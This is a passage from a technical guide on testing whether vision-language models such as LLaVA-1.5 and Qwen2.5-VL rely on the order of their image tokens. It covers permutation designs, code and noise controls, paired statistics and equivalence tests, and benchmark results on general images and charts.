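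Mirroring the picture itself, unlike permuting its tokens, moves the cup to the other side before the encoder processes the image. The correct answer changes, and the tokens' content and slots both indicate the new location. Both hypotheses then predict the same answer, so the result can't distinguish them. The mirrored picture is still useful for selecting questions. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to a picture and its mirror image on 46% of left–right questions, mostly because it answered "left" to both. Such questions can't reveal a swap, so the analysis should include only questions that the model answers correctly for both the original and the mirrored picture.

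This selection works less well for vertical flips. On What'sUp, flipping the pictures vertically left 28–50% of the "on" and "under" answers unchanged, while mirroring them horizontally left only 0–4% of the left–right answers unchanged. A cup may still count as "on" a table when the picture is upside down.

Two other manipulations look similar but don't create this conflict. Abhinandan and colleagues reversed only the second of two copies of the image in Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* replaces strips of visual tokens with strips from another image, which changes their content.

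### One question under every permutation

Suppose the cup is in row 8, column 4, and the plate is in row 14, column 17, each occupying a single patch. The question is "Is the cup left of the plate?", and the correct answer is yes. The table also includes a third, cruder hypothesis, that the model treats "left" as "earlier in the sequence".

| Manipulation | Cup's new row, column | Plate's new row, column | Location from content | Location from slots | "Left" means "earlier" |
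|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 4 | 14, 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Horizontal flip | 8, 19 | 14, 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Half-row shift | 8, 16 | 14, 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vertical flip | 15, 4 | 9, 17 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full reversal | 15, 19 | 9, 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Transpose | 4, 8 | 17, 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shuffle within rows | 8, any | 14, any | Yes | Guess | Yes |
| Shuffle within 4 by 4 blocks | 8–11, 4–7 | 12–15, 16–19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
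| Whole 4 by 4 blocks move at random | any | any | Yes | Guess | Guess |
| Full random shuffle | any | any | Yes | Guess | Guess |
| Mirrored picture, tokens in raster order | 8, 19 | 14, 6 | No | No | Yes |

Under the third hypothesis, the horizontal flip doesn't change the answer because the two objects are in different rows and the cup's row still comes first. If both were in the same row, the flip would also reverse their order in the sequence, so a test set should include both arrangements. The transpose should leave the answer unchanged here only because the cup is also higher than the plate. If the cup were at the lower left, the transpose would move it to the right of the plate, and a model that reads location from slots should answer no.

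A model that always answers yes would match the "location from content" column in every row but the last. A second cue conflict helps to rule out this bias. The experimenter mirrors the picture before the encoder and then flips the tokens after the connector, which returns the cup and the plate to their original slots. Content now indicates that the cup is on the right, while slots indicate that it is on the left. A model that relies on content should answer no, while a model that relies on slots or always answers yes should answer yes. Also asking "Is the cup right of the plate?" guards against the same bias.

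The table assumes that a model uses one source throughout. Real models may combine sources, in which case a flip should change only some answers, most likely those where the content gives weak evidence of location.

### A graded series

A practical series shuffles tokens within blocks of 2, 4, 8 and 12 tokens per side, then ends with the full shuffle. Each step is stronger than the last by both order measures. In LLaVA-1.5, a 4 by 4 block covers 56 by 56 pixels of the resized image. The cup and the plate stay on their own sides of the midline up to blocks of 12 by 12, so a model that uses slots to locate them should keep answering correctly until the full shuffle. If accuracy falls with blocks of 2 by 2, the cause is probably the broken local order rather than the objects' new locations.

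Text researchers have used a smoother scale. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) draws each word order with a probability that depends on the number of reversed pairs d and a parameter θ:

P(order) = exp(−θd) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Large positive values of θ give almost the original order, zero gives a random shuffle and large negative values give almost a full reversal. For images this scale is lopsided. Mild settings mostly exchange horizontal neighbours, because vertical neighbours are much farther apart in the sequence. Blocks treat the two directions more evenly.

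Randomly moving whole 4 by 4 blocks is a useful addition to the full shuffle. Both reverse nearly the same number of token pairs and move tokens nearly the same distance, but the block shuffle keeps 79% of neighbours together and the full shuffle keeps almost none. If only the full shuffle hurts performance, the model depends more on local order than on the overall layout.

Every series should include the horizontal flip and the shuffle inside 2 by 2 blocks. Both move tokens by 12 slots on average and reverse the order of 3–4% of token pairs, but only the flip exchanges left and right. If the flip switches many more left–right answers to their opposites than the shuffle does, neither the average distance moved nor the share of pairs reversed can explain the difference. The vertical flip and the full reversal come last because they also change how far each part of the picture is from the question.

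## Controls and statistics for a permutation experiment

If accuracy falls by a point after a shuffle, the cause may be the lost token order, a bug, or numerical noise. If accuracy stays the same, the questions may not have needed the image. The controls below separate these cases. They are listed in the order an experimenter would run them, because an early failure invalidates the later results.

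### Checks on the code

The first run uses the identity permutation, which leaves every token in its original slot. It must use the same new code as the real shuffles, and the model's output scores must match those of the unmodified code. A mismatch points to a side effect of the new code, such as a changed prompt or wrong position IDs. Cui and colleagues also re-ran the original condition before each of their later permutation controls and reproduced the original prediction on every question.

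The next check permutes the tokens, applies the inverse permutation and compares the result with the original. The two should match exactly, because moving vectors involves no arithmetic. This catches a shuffle that isn't a permutation. One easy mistake is to draw 576 random slot numbers with replacement. Some tokens then appear several times and about 37% (212 of 576) don't appear at all, so any drop in accuracy could come from missing parts of the picture.

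A random shuffle or a shift by one column is best for this check. Flips and reversals are their own inverses, so they can't reveal code that uses a permutation's inverse by mistake. This mistake is harmless in an ordinary random shuffle, but if position IDs are supposed to move with their tokens, it gives most tokens the wrong ID.

Both checks also pass if the permutation never reaches the model, for instance because the code permutes the placeholders. The experimenter should therefore confirm that the vectors entering the backbone's first layer are in the new order and that a real shuffle changes the output scores at least slightly.

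### Noise and random seeds

The same-order control repeats the run on the unshuffled input and counts how many answers change. Some may change even under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring next token, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions can therefore change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding 0.8 to 100 once gives 101.

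*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast GPU software chooses the order of additions according to the size of the computation, so a prompt can get slightly different scores in a batch than it gets alone. If the two best options are nearly tied, this can change the answer. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the output for a prompt run in a batch of eight copies differed from the single-copy output from token 58 on, while batches of 32 and 128 copies matched it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that results varied substantially in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, but hardly at all in 32-bit.

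All runs should therefore use greedy decoding on the same hardware, with the same number format and batch size. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), which compares inference software, uses a batch size of one for this reason.

Even so, a same-order control can underestimate the noise. A repeat on the same machine may match the first run bit for bit, which suggests there is no noise. But a shuffle changes the order in which attention adds up the visual tokens, so even a perfectly invariant model would produce slightly different scores. It is safer to also repeat the unshuffled run with other batch sizes, as *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) does in a study of model compression.

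Tied scores are a related problem. Cui and colleagues scored most of their runs in bfloat16, and two options sometimes got the same score. Their code then chose the first option, which on their main benchmark was always "left" or "above". In InternVL3-2B, mirroring the position IDs changed 2.5% of the left–right answers, but only 1.7% once the researchers removed questions with ties. In the two Qwen2.5-VL models, the shares fell from 0.5% and 0.3% to zero. The order of the options can matter even more, so it's worth running both orders. Mirroring the vertical arrangement of the IDs in InternVL3-2B changed 4.2% of up–down answers with the original option order and 12.6% with the options swapped.

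Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, show how much a same-order control can matter. Their audit, Facet-Probe, tests 18 multimodal models with reordered answer options, text passages, documents and images. It reorders whole images rather than patches, but the same control applies directly to patch permutation. Each model answers a question in six orders, and the question counts as a flip if the six answers aren't all the same. For the control, the model gets the original order six times. On MedFrameQA, a set of medical questions with several images each, the flip rate of Gemini-Pro 3.1 was 10% across orders and 3% with the same order. For Gemini-Flash 3, the rates were 14% and 10%, so most of its apparent sensitivity to order could be noise. They ran this control at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) only on the two Gemini models, which makes the other models'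 flip rates harder to interpret.

The control needs as many runs as the experiment. If a model departs from its usual answer in 5% of runs, independently, at least one of six runs will give a different answer on about 26% of questions. The share of questions whose answer changes across six runs is therefore not comparable with the share that changes between two.

A random shuffle needs several seeds, and the write-up should state whether all images share one permutation or each image gets a new one. A fixed permutation tests a single arbitrary order, which might put the middle of every image next to the question. Drawing a new permutation for each image averages over many orders within one run. In both cases, the experimenter should save the permutations and reuse them for every model, as Paruchuri and colleagues did with their orderings. The order also has to stay the same while the model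 writes its answer, because software that reprocesses the whole prompt for each new word could otherwise reshuffle the image partway through.

A question that is easy under one shuffle will usually be easy under another, so five seeds on 1,400 questions don't give 7,000 independent observations. Averaging each question's scores over the seeds before computing uncertainty avoids counting them as independent. Cui and colleagues pooled three seeds in one of their controls and warn that this overstates the precision of the result.

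### How much the picture contributes

Unchanged accuracy after a shuffle means little if the model could have answered without the image. The simplest floor, or score without the information under test, is the model's accuracy when the image is left out. Suppose a model scores 62% with the image and 42% without it. Losing one point after a shuffle is then a loss of 5% of the image's contribution. If the model scores 60% without the image, the same one-point loss is half of the contribution.

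Leaving out the visual tokens also shortens the prompt, so a plain grey picture is a useful alternative. Cui and colleagues used one on CV-Bench, which includes spatial questions about photographs. About 64% of the wrong answers from their three main models matched the answers given for a grey picture.

Using a picture from another question gives a more realistic baseline. The model gets ordinary visual tokens in the usual number, so it has no obvious sign that the relevant picture is missing. If it scores higher with a wrong picture than with none, part of the picture's apparent benefit comes from having any picture at all. Some wrong pictures will fit the question by chance, especially with yes/no questions, so the baseline score isn't zero.

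Averaging all the visual tokens gives a floor that keeps some of the content but none of the order, because the average is the same for every order. Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with progressively fewer tokens, down to a single averaged one, and the largest loss on three standard benchmarks was 8.5%. Shuffling is unlikely to reveal anything on questions that a model can answer from one averaged token. Because the model was retrained, this result is better evidence about the questions than about the original LLaVA-1.5. Without retraining, an experimenter could copy the average into all 576 slots, which at least preserves the length of the prompt.

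### Positive and matched controls

A null result is convincing only if the same set-up detects an effect where there should be one. Shuffling the words of the question is an easy test because they pass through the same backbone as the image tokens, with the same causal mask and position encoding. The instructions and answer options should stay in place. If even this shuffle changes few answers, the questions or the scoring are too insensitive.

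The size of this effect isn't directly comparable with that of shuffling visual tokens, because shuffling words can change the question's meaning. Swapping the two nouns in "Is the cup left of the plate?" is cleaner because it reverses the correct answer. Cui and colleagues did this with left–right and up–down questions. After the swap, a model gave the same relation again on 64–93% of the questions it had got wrong. Questions like these are poorly suited to a permutation test.

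The other positive control is a visual task that needs token order. Qi and colleagues built a synthetic set, 2DS, with simple coloured shapes in random places, so that everyday knowledge gives no clue to the answer. Cui and colleagues report that shuffling the tokens sharply lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on this kind of question but barely changes its score on CV-Bench. The model must score high enough before the shuffle for its score to fall. In Qi and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 71–80% of the 2DS questions about absolute position, but only 34–39% of those about relative position.

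A matched control applies an equally large change that shouldn't have the predicted effect. Cui and colleagues mirrored the token order from left to right in the Qwen2.5-VL models, and 2.3–2.9% of left–right answers changed. Mirroring the order from top to bottom, the matched control, changed 3.7–4.4% of the same answers. The horizontal mirror therefore gave no evidence that token order contributes to the models' sense of direction.

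### Why accuracy can hide changed answers

The change in accuracy shows only the difference between the number of right answers that a shuffle makes wrong and the number of wrong answers it makes right. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 four-option questions right, and the shuffle changes 5% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. The model loses 25 right answers. It also changes 75 wrong answers, and if a third of these become correct, it gains 25. Accuracy is still 50%, although 100 answers have changed.

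*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar balance in compressed language models. Across six ways of storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, accuracy moved by no more than 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The paper's explanation is that the gap in probability between the best and second-best options is smaller when a model answers wrongly, so a slight disturbance is more likely to swap them. With one 4-bit method, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 changed 3.8% of its right answers and 9.5% of its wrong ones. The same argument should apply to a token shuffle, although it is a different kind of disturbance.

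Dutta and colleagues left out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised their multiple-choice figures by another 20–40%. A permutation test should include them, because they also show that the order affected the output. (They can't occur in yes/no questions.)

The answer-change rate isn't enough on its own either, because it includes noise and doesn't show whether the model got worse. A report therefore needs both accuracy and the answer-change rate, each given with its value in the same-order control. The model's scores for the answer options are also worth saving, because they can reveal an effect too small to change any answers.

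### A paired comparison

Suppose a model answers 1,400 questions with the original order and again after a shuffle.

| | Right after the shuffle | Wrong after the shuffle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 808 | 60 | 868 |
| Wrong before | 45 | 487 | 532 |
| Total | 853 | 547 | 1,400 |

Accuracy falls from 62.0% to 60.9%, a net loss of 15 questions or 1.07 points. McNemar's test ignores the 1,295 questions on which the model was right both times or wrong both times. If the shuffle had no net effect, each of the other 105 would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, as in a series of coin tosses. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is

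(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 45)² / (60 + 45) = 225 / 105 ≈ 2.14

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.14. The exact version of the test, which Abhinandan and colleagues used to compare prompt layouts, gives about 0.17. The loss is not statistically significant in either case.

A confidence interval is more informative. With n questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(105 − 225/1,400) / 1,400 ≈ 0.73 points

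The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 0.4. If we wrongly treated the two runs as separate sets of questions, the margin of error would be 3.6 points instead of 1.4.

We can't compute the paired interval from the two accuracies alone, because it also depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If the shuffle had made 16 right answers wrong and only one wrong answer right, the net loss would still be 15 questions, but the p-value would be about 0.0003. Qi and colleagues report drops of 0.2 to 2.7 points without these counts. Lee and colleagues report averages, in which losses on one benchmark can also cancel gains on another.

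A paired bootstrap gives a similar interval without the formula. It draws 1,400 questions at random with replacement, keeps both answers to each question and recalculates the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If several questions share a picture, the bootstrap should draw pictures instead of questions. Cui and colleagues treat the What'sUp questions as independent, although the same objects appear in several of them, and note that their intervals are therefore somewhat too narrow.

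### Testing for equivalence

With a p-value of 0.14, the data are compatible with no net loss and equally compatible with a loss of 2 points, so they do not show that the model is invariant. A smaller experiment would be less likely to find a significant loss, so treating "not significant" as "invariant" makes invariance easier to claim with a weaker test.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the change is large enough to matter, and the data must show otherwise. Before looking at the results, the experimenter chooses a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. The experimenter can claim equivalence only if two one-sided tests reject both a loss and a gain of that size or more. With the usual 5% level for each test, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

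In the example, the 90% interval runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.1, so the shuffle would pass with a margin of 3 points and fail with a margin of 2. The experimenter has to choose the margin before seeing the interval, because afterwards they could pick one that gives the result they want. The no-image floor is a sensible basis for the choice. If the image adds 20 points over that floor, a 2-point margin allows the shuffle to remove up to a tenth of that gain.

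If a shuffle changes answers from right to wrong or the reverse on 7.5% of questions, as here, but has no true net effect on accuracy, about 1,600 questions give an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points. A margin of 1 point requires about 6,400 questions for the same chance.

A result can also be both statistically significant and equivalent. In the version with 16 losses and one gain, the drop is highly significant, but its 90% interval runs from 0.6 to 1.6 points, so it passes an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. The model does get slightly worse, but by less than the experimenter decided would matter.

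Passing such a test shows only that accuracy is nearly the same. Suppose that 35 of the 487 answers that were wrong both times changed from one wrong option to another. The shuffle then changed 140 answers in total, or 10%. If only 14 answers (1%) changed in the same-order control, order accounts for roughly 9 points of the answer-change rate. The model's accuracy stays within 3 points, but its answers aren't invariant to token order. A claim about individual answers needs its own margin, applied to the difference in answer-change rate between the shuffle and the same-order control.

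### Unfamiliar input

A clear drop in accuracy may simply reflect unfamiliarity, because a model trained only on tokens in raster order has never seen shuffled ones.

One control is to add questions whose answers don't depend on layout. When Cui and colleagues mirrored the column information in the encoder's position code, two Qwen2.5-VL models lost 15.6 and 18.3 points on counting questions. Mirroring doesn't change the number of objects, and the models' scores didn't drop when the images themselves were mirrored. The edit evidently disrupted their processing in a way that had little to do with left and right. If a token shuffle hurts counting as much as it hurts left–right questions, the same caution applies to attributing the drop to lost spatial information.

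Training on permuted order is a more direct test. The experimenter trains three copies of a model on the same data for the same time, one with raster order, one with a single fixed permutation and one with a new random order for every image. Under a fixed permutation, each slot always stands for the same place in the picture, so the model can learn the new layout. If this copy does as well as the raster copy, raster order has no special advantage and unfamiliarity can explain at least part of the original drop. The copy trained on random orders cannot learn which place a slot stands for. If it also does as well as the raster copy, the content of the tokens is enough for these questions. If it does worse while the fixed-order copy matches the raster copy, a consistent order provides something that the content doesn't.

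This comparison shows what a model can learn, which may differ from what the original model does. A copy trained on random orders might learn to extract locations from token content, even if the original relied on slots. Training time must also be equal, since a few extra hours of fine-tuning on shuffled tokens could raise accuracy for unrelated reasons.

Existing work covers only parts of this design. *Pts3D-LLM* compares random orders with stable ones in models for 3D scenes. *Directed-Tokens* (2025) builds on LLaVA-1.5's training and shuffles 14-by-14-pixel patches of the image before encoding. Because the encoder processes a scrambled image, the results don't show whether the backbone could adapt to shuffled tokens from an intact one.

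### A checklist for published results

- **Site and permutation.** Does the paper state where it permuted, whether the position IDs moved with the tokens, and whether the order was fixed or redrawn for each image?
- **Code.** Did the identity permutation reproduce the baseline, and did the shuffled tokens reach the backbone?
- **Noise.** How many answers changed in a same-order control with the same number of runs? Without one, small answer-change rates mean little.
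- **Seeds.** Are there several, and does the paper average them for each question before calculating intervals?
- **Floors.** How far is the original score above the scores with no picture and with a wrong one? If the gap is only a few points, the test had little to detect.
- **Positive control.** Did the same code produce a clear drop on a task that needs order and that the model could do beforehand?
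- **Changed answers.** Does the paper give the counts for right to wrong, wrong to right and wrong to wrong, or only accuracy?
- **Claims of invariance.** Is there an equivalence margin, and did the researchers set it before they saw the results?
- **Claims of order use.** Did questions that don't depend on layout hold up under the same permutation, or did the researchers train a model on permuted order?

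## Results on general questions about images

Qi and colleagues applied their token shuffle to the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, without retraining it, and tested the model on four benchmarks of general questions about images. The position IDs presumably stayed with the slots rather than moving with the tokens, as they do by default in LLaVA-1.5.

| Benchmark | Kind of question | Original score | Shuffled score | Change in points |
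|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Questions that people wrote about photographs, with short free-form answers | 78.2 | 77.35 | −0.85 |
| POPE | Whether a named object is in the picture (yes or no) | 87.3 | 87.10 | −0.2 |
| GQA | Questions that a program built from lists of a photograph's objects, their attributes and their relations | 61.36 | 58.62 | −2.74 |
| CV-Bench 2D | How many objects of one kind there are, or where one object is relative to another (multiple choice) | 56.59 | 56.26 | −0.33 |

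After a full shuffle, which separates almost all neighbouring patches, the model kept between 95.5% and 99.8% of its score. In an example from the study, it still described a picture correctly.

GQA lost more than three times as many points as VQAv2. This may be because GQA questions can involve several steps. To answer "What is the man to the left of the bus holding?", the model has to find the bus, use a spatial relation to pick out the right man, and identify the object he is holding. A POPE question only requires finding one object anywhere in the picture. Scoring may also contribute, because a GQA answer has to match one expected word or phrase, so a slight change in the model's output can lose a full point, while VQAv2 gives partial credit for answers that only some of its human annotators gave. Both explanations are guesses, since Qi and colleagues don't break down the GQA loss by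 question type. GQA labels its questions by type, so it would be easy to compare the loss on relations with the loss on attributes.

### Which losses exceed the noise

Qi and colleagues report no same-order control, no results for individual seeds and no counts of changed answers. We can still estimate the noise from the size of each benchmark.

CV-Bench 2D has 1,438 questions, 788 about counting and 650 about spatial relations, so a loss of 0.33 points is about five questions. This loss can't be distinguished from noise, however many answers changed. The evidence for a real effect would be strongest if the shuffle made five right answers wrong and no wrong answers right. Even then, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual 5% threshold. The evidence is weaker if answers changed in both directions. With 38 losses and 33 gains, for instance, the 95% interval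 runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.8.

The result does limit how large the loss could be. Even if 145 questions (10%) changed between right and wrong, the interval would extend only to a loss of 2.0 points. But the benchmark mixes relation and counting questions, so the overall score can hide a smaller effect on one kind. If accuracy fell by 2 points on the relation questions and stayed the same on counting, the overall score would fall by only 0.9 points.

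The losses on GQA and VQAv2 are too large to be noise, assuming that Qi and colleagues used the usual test sets. GQA's has 12,578 questions, so 2.74 points correspond to about 345. Even if a fifth of all questions had changed between right and wrong, the 95% interval would run from a loss of 2.0 to a loss of 3.5 points. VQAv2 has more than 100,000 test questions, which makes a loss of 0.85 points equally clear. The 0.2 points on POPE are doubtful. (The study also lists the unshuffled model's GQA score as 61.36 in one place and 61.46 in another, a discrepancy half the size of the POPE loss.)

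### Retraining with fewer tokens

In the retraining experiment, Qi and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens to 256, 64, 16 and one. They did this with average pooling, replacing neighbouring tokens with their mean after the connector. With 64 tokens, each stands for a block of 3 by 3 patches, and with 16 tokens, a block of 6 by 6. The single token is the average of the whole image. On GQA, POPE and CV-Bench 2D, the largest loss at any of these sizes was 8.5 points.

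The one-token model reached its score without using token order, since a single token has no order. Using many tokens therefore adds at most 8.5 points on these benchmarks over a model trained to use one, and that gain includes the benefit of finer detail as well as order. This leaves little room for a shuffle test on such questions to show an effect.

Shuffling the visual tokens lowered the GQA score by 2.74 points, while replacing all 576 tokens with a single token lowered it by at most 8.5. The shuffling loss is therefore at least 32% of the loss from using a single token, and may be a considerable part of what separate tokens contribute, even though it is small relative to a score of 61. Part of the shuffling loss may come from unfamiliar input, because only the compressed models were retrained.

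The experiment doesn't show that the questions can be answered without any spatial information. The encoder adds position embeddings long before the averaging, so the mean vector could retain traces of where things were in the image, and the backbone could learn to use them during retraining.

### How little POPE requires

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested how much of the image a model needs for POPE by randomly deleting visual tokens just before the backbone. Deleting 75% of the tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% in LLaVA-1.5 and in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Without any image, all seven models they tested dropped to near chance.

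Answering POPE's questions therefore requires the image, but a random quarter of the tokens is nearly enough. The image raises LLaVA-1.5's score about 37 points above guessing, and shuffling the tokens lowered it by only 0.2 points. Lan and colleagues caution that the encoder may already have copied information about the deleted patches into the remaining ones. They found a similar tolerance when they blacked out or blurred parts of the picture before encoding.

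They also edited pictures that contained the object they asked about. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" for 97% of the originals and 87% of the versions with the object's pixels blacked out. The black area keeps the object's outline, which may have helped, but the model also answered "yes" for 63% of pictures in which an unrelated object replaced the original one. Many of its correct answers on POPE probably depend on the surrounding scene. Shuffling keeps the tokens for that scene in the input, so the model can still use a kitchen to guess that a fork is present.

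The same experiments show that accuracy can miss changes in how strongly a model favors an answer. When Lan and colleagues removed the object, the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" shrank, but the answer often stayed the same. Shuffling the visual tokens could also shrink this difference for many answers and leave the POPE score almost the same.

### Repetitions on other models

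In the closest replication, *TIVS* (Qiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLLaVA, a small relative of LLaVA with a 1.1-billion-parameter backbone, on 192 POPE questions about 32 pictures. The encoder's output was permuted just before the connector, which is equivalent to shuffling the tokens if the connector processes each token separately. The model answered 79.17% of the questions correctly with the tokens in their original order. Three random shuffles lowered accuracy by an average of 0.17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.47 to a gain of 3.30, so the sample is too small to exclude a loss of 3 points.

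On average, each shuffle changed 4.69% of the answers, for a total of 27 changes over the three shuffles. Since POPE answers are either yes or no, the figures imply that 14 went from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. In an earlier run with 64 questions, four answers changed and accuracy stayed the same.

Some of these changes may have little to do with order. Qiao and colleagues also rounded the features to 8 bits, which alters each number slightly but keeps the order intact. Rounding changed 3.65% of the answers, or about seven per run, compared with 4.69%, or about nine, for a shuffle. The experiment had no same-order control, but this comparison suggests that much of the 4.69% consists of answers so nearly tied that any small disturbance would change them. If 4.69% of answers also changed in LLaVA-1.5, the 95% margin of error on POPE's usual 9,000 questions would be about 0.45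 points, and the 0.2-point difference that Qi and colleagues measured would be well within it.

Changing the vectors reduced accuracy far more than changing their order. When Qiao and colleagues replaced them with random vectors that had the same mean and spread in each feature, accuracy fell to 54.17%, close to guessing. On a subset of 48 questions, accuracy was 47.92% when they mixed the original vectors in a way that preserved their mean and covariance exactly. The questions are therefore sensitive enough to detect a loss of visual content. TinyLLaVA needed the individual vectors, unlike the retrained LLaVA-1.5, which could do well with the average of the tokens.

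Published tests on newer models cover narrower changes. Zhang and colleagues also ran their position-ID shuffles on questions about which attribute belongs to which object, where layout should matter little. LLaVA-OneVision scored 94.33% before shuffling and 94.27% after. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 90.79% to 90.62% when they shuffled the height and width coordinates, and to 87.92% when they also shuffled the time coordinate. The time coordinate is the same throughout an image, so shuffling it should have no effect. The extra loss more likely reflects variation between random shuffles, or an edit that changed more than intended.

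Cui and colleagues changed the token order in two Qwen2.5-VL models from row by row to column by column, keeping each token's ID. On CV-Bench's relation questions, this changed 3.1–3.9% of left–right answers and 7.9–15.4% of up–down answers. The newer models are therefore not strictly invariant to token order either, at least on vertical relations.

*Random Wins All* (2026) describes a version of LLaVA-1.5 in which the visual tokens take a new random order in every layer of the backbone, in both training and testing. Its scores rose on every benchmark tried, including VQAv2, GQA and POPE. This is good evidence that a model can learn to answer such questions without raster order. But the paper describes the position encodings as "aligned with the positions of the vision tokens", which suggests that each token kept its original position ID. If so, the shuffle randomized only which patches could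 attend to which, and RoPE still supplied the original positions.

None of these experiments repeats the full four-benchmark comparison on an open model from 2025 or 2026. The evidence for small losses on VQAv2 and GQA still comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model.

### A bag of tokens?

Qi and colleagues conclude that vision-language models have a strong "bag-of-tokens" tendency. The term comes from bag-of-words models, which count the words in a text and ignore their order. Taken strictly, it means that the answer depends only on which visual vectors are present and how often each occurs. Qiao and colleagues write this collection as a multiset:

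M(Z) = {{z₁, z₂, …, z_N}}

A shuffle preserves M(Z) exactly, so a strict bag-of-tokens model would give the same answer for every order.

There is good reason to think that LLaVA-1.5 relies little on the order of image tokens. Its backbone has both a causal mask and RoPE, and its training used only raster order, so it could have learned to rely on that order. Shuffling should then lower performance both by removing information and by presenting unfamiliar input. The losses were small even with both effects combined, so the model's actual reliance on order may be smaller still. Weak reliance on order would also explain why such models recognize objects well but often confuse left and right. Qi and colleagues propose that the visual vectors are so large that they overwhelm the position signal.

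They also argue that treating the image as a bag of tokens deprives the model of the image's spatial structure, but this doesn't follow from the shuffle. A visual token may well contain its place in the picture, because the encoder has added a position embedding to it. A model could therefore ignore the order of the tokens completely and still locate everything. Shuffling the words of "dog bites man", by contrast, loses the information about who bit whom, because a word doesn't contain its place in the sentence.

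The rival explanation is that the scores stayed high because many of the questions need little layout, and for the rest the tokens already contain their locations. The POPE results fit both explanations equally well, since a model needs neither order nor location to tell whether an object is present. CV-Bench could distinguish between them, because a model without any spatial structure should score near 50% on the two-option relation questions even before the shuffle. But Qi and colleagues report only the combined score for relations and counting, so we can't tell from their table which explanation is right for LLaVA-1.5.

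Results from newer models support the view that visual tokens themselves carry spatial information. The Qwen and InternVL3 models in Cui and colleagues' study answered 72–93% of CV-Bench's left–right questions correctly. Changing the token order made little difference, but removing the encoder's column information from three of the models lowered accuracy to 48–50%. Experiments in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* also indicate that the visual tokens carry the order of objects. Swapping the tokens of two coloured squares along with the background strips around them switched the model's answer, but swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably do so.

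The loss of 2.74 points on GQA is hard to reconcile with either reading in its pure form. Shuffling would not lower the score of a strict bag-of-tokens model, or of a model that takes every location from the tokens' content. The order therefore affected at least some answers, either because it carried information or because the shuffled input was unfamiliar.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks may be too weak to test spatial reasoning, so they built a synthetic set of coloured shapes. Cui and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 does much worse on spatial questions after a shuffle, which rules out the strict bag-of-tokens claim. The backbone can depend on token order, but most questions in the four general benchmarks do not require it to.

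## Results on charts, documents and printed text

Unlike most questions in the general benchmarks, questions about charts and documents require reading, and shuffling the image tokens can sharply lower scores on them. In an early test by Lee and colleagues from October 2024, LLaVA-NeXT lost nearly half its score on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and LLaVA-OneVision lost more than a third.

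### Three models on ten benchmarks

LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT have 7 billion parameters and LLaVA-OneVision has 8 billion. The training data for the two newer models included charts, diagrams and mathematics, but LLaVA-1.5's instruction data did not. Each cell gives the score before and after the shuffle.

| Benchmark | Kind of question | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
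| ChartQA | Charts, free-form answers | 16.92 → 14.08 | 66.06 → 34.55 | 93.52 → 58.26 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with charts and figures | 24.70 → 21.20 | 32.00 → 21.70 | 61.80 → 53.50 |
| AI2D | Science diagrams with labels | 53.34 → 52.69 | 64.02 → 64.02 | 81.25 → 75.58 |
| SQA-IMG | Science questions with a picture | 65.59 → 65.44 | 62.12 → 62.12 | 94.00 → 89.24 |
| MM-Vet | Open questions that combine skills, including text reading | 31.50 → 30.40 | 43.50 → 43.40 | 57.80 → 47.60 |
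| LLaVA-W | 60 open questions about 24 varied pictures | 67.50 → 66.20 | 75.50 → 75.80 | 87.40 → 82.30 |
| MMStar | Multiple-choice questions that need the picture | 34.20 → 33.33 | 37.80 → 36.87 | 59.87 → 54.93 |
| MMVP | Visual details such as orientation and viewpoint | 34.67 → 36.00 | 36.67 → 37.33 | 60.67 → 59.33 |
| Q-Bench | Image quality, such as clarity and colour | 59.73 → 59.60 | 63.55 → 62.54 | 77.26 → 76.99 |
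| MME | Yes/no questions on perception and reasoning, in points up to 2,800 | 1850.07 → 1874.60 | 1874.42 → 1890.19 | 1982.5 → 1964.3 |

MMVP and Q-Bench scores hardly changed for any model. MMVP has 150 pairs of questions, and a pair normally counts only if both answers are right, so its changes amount to one or two pairs.

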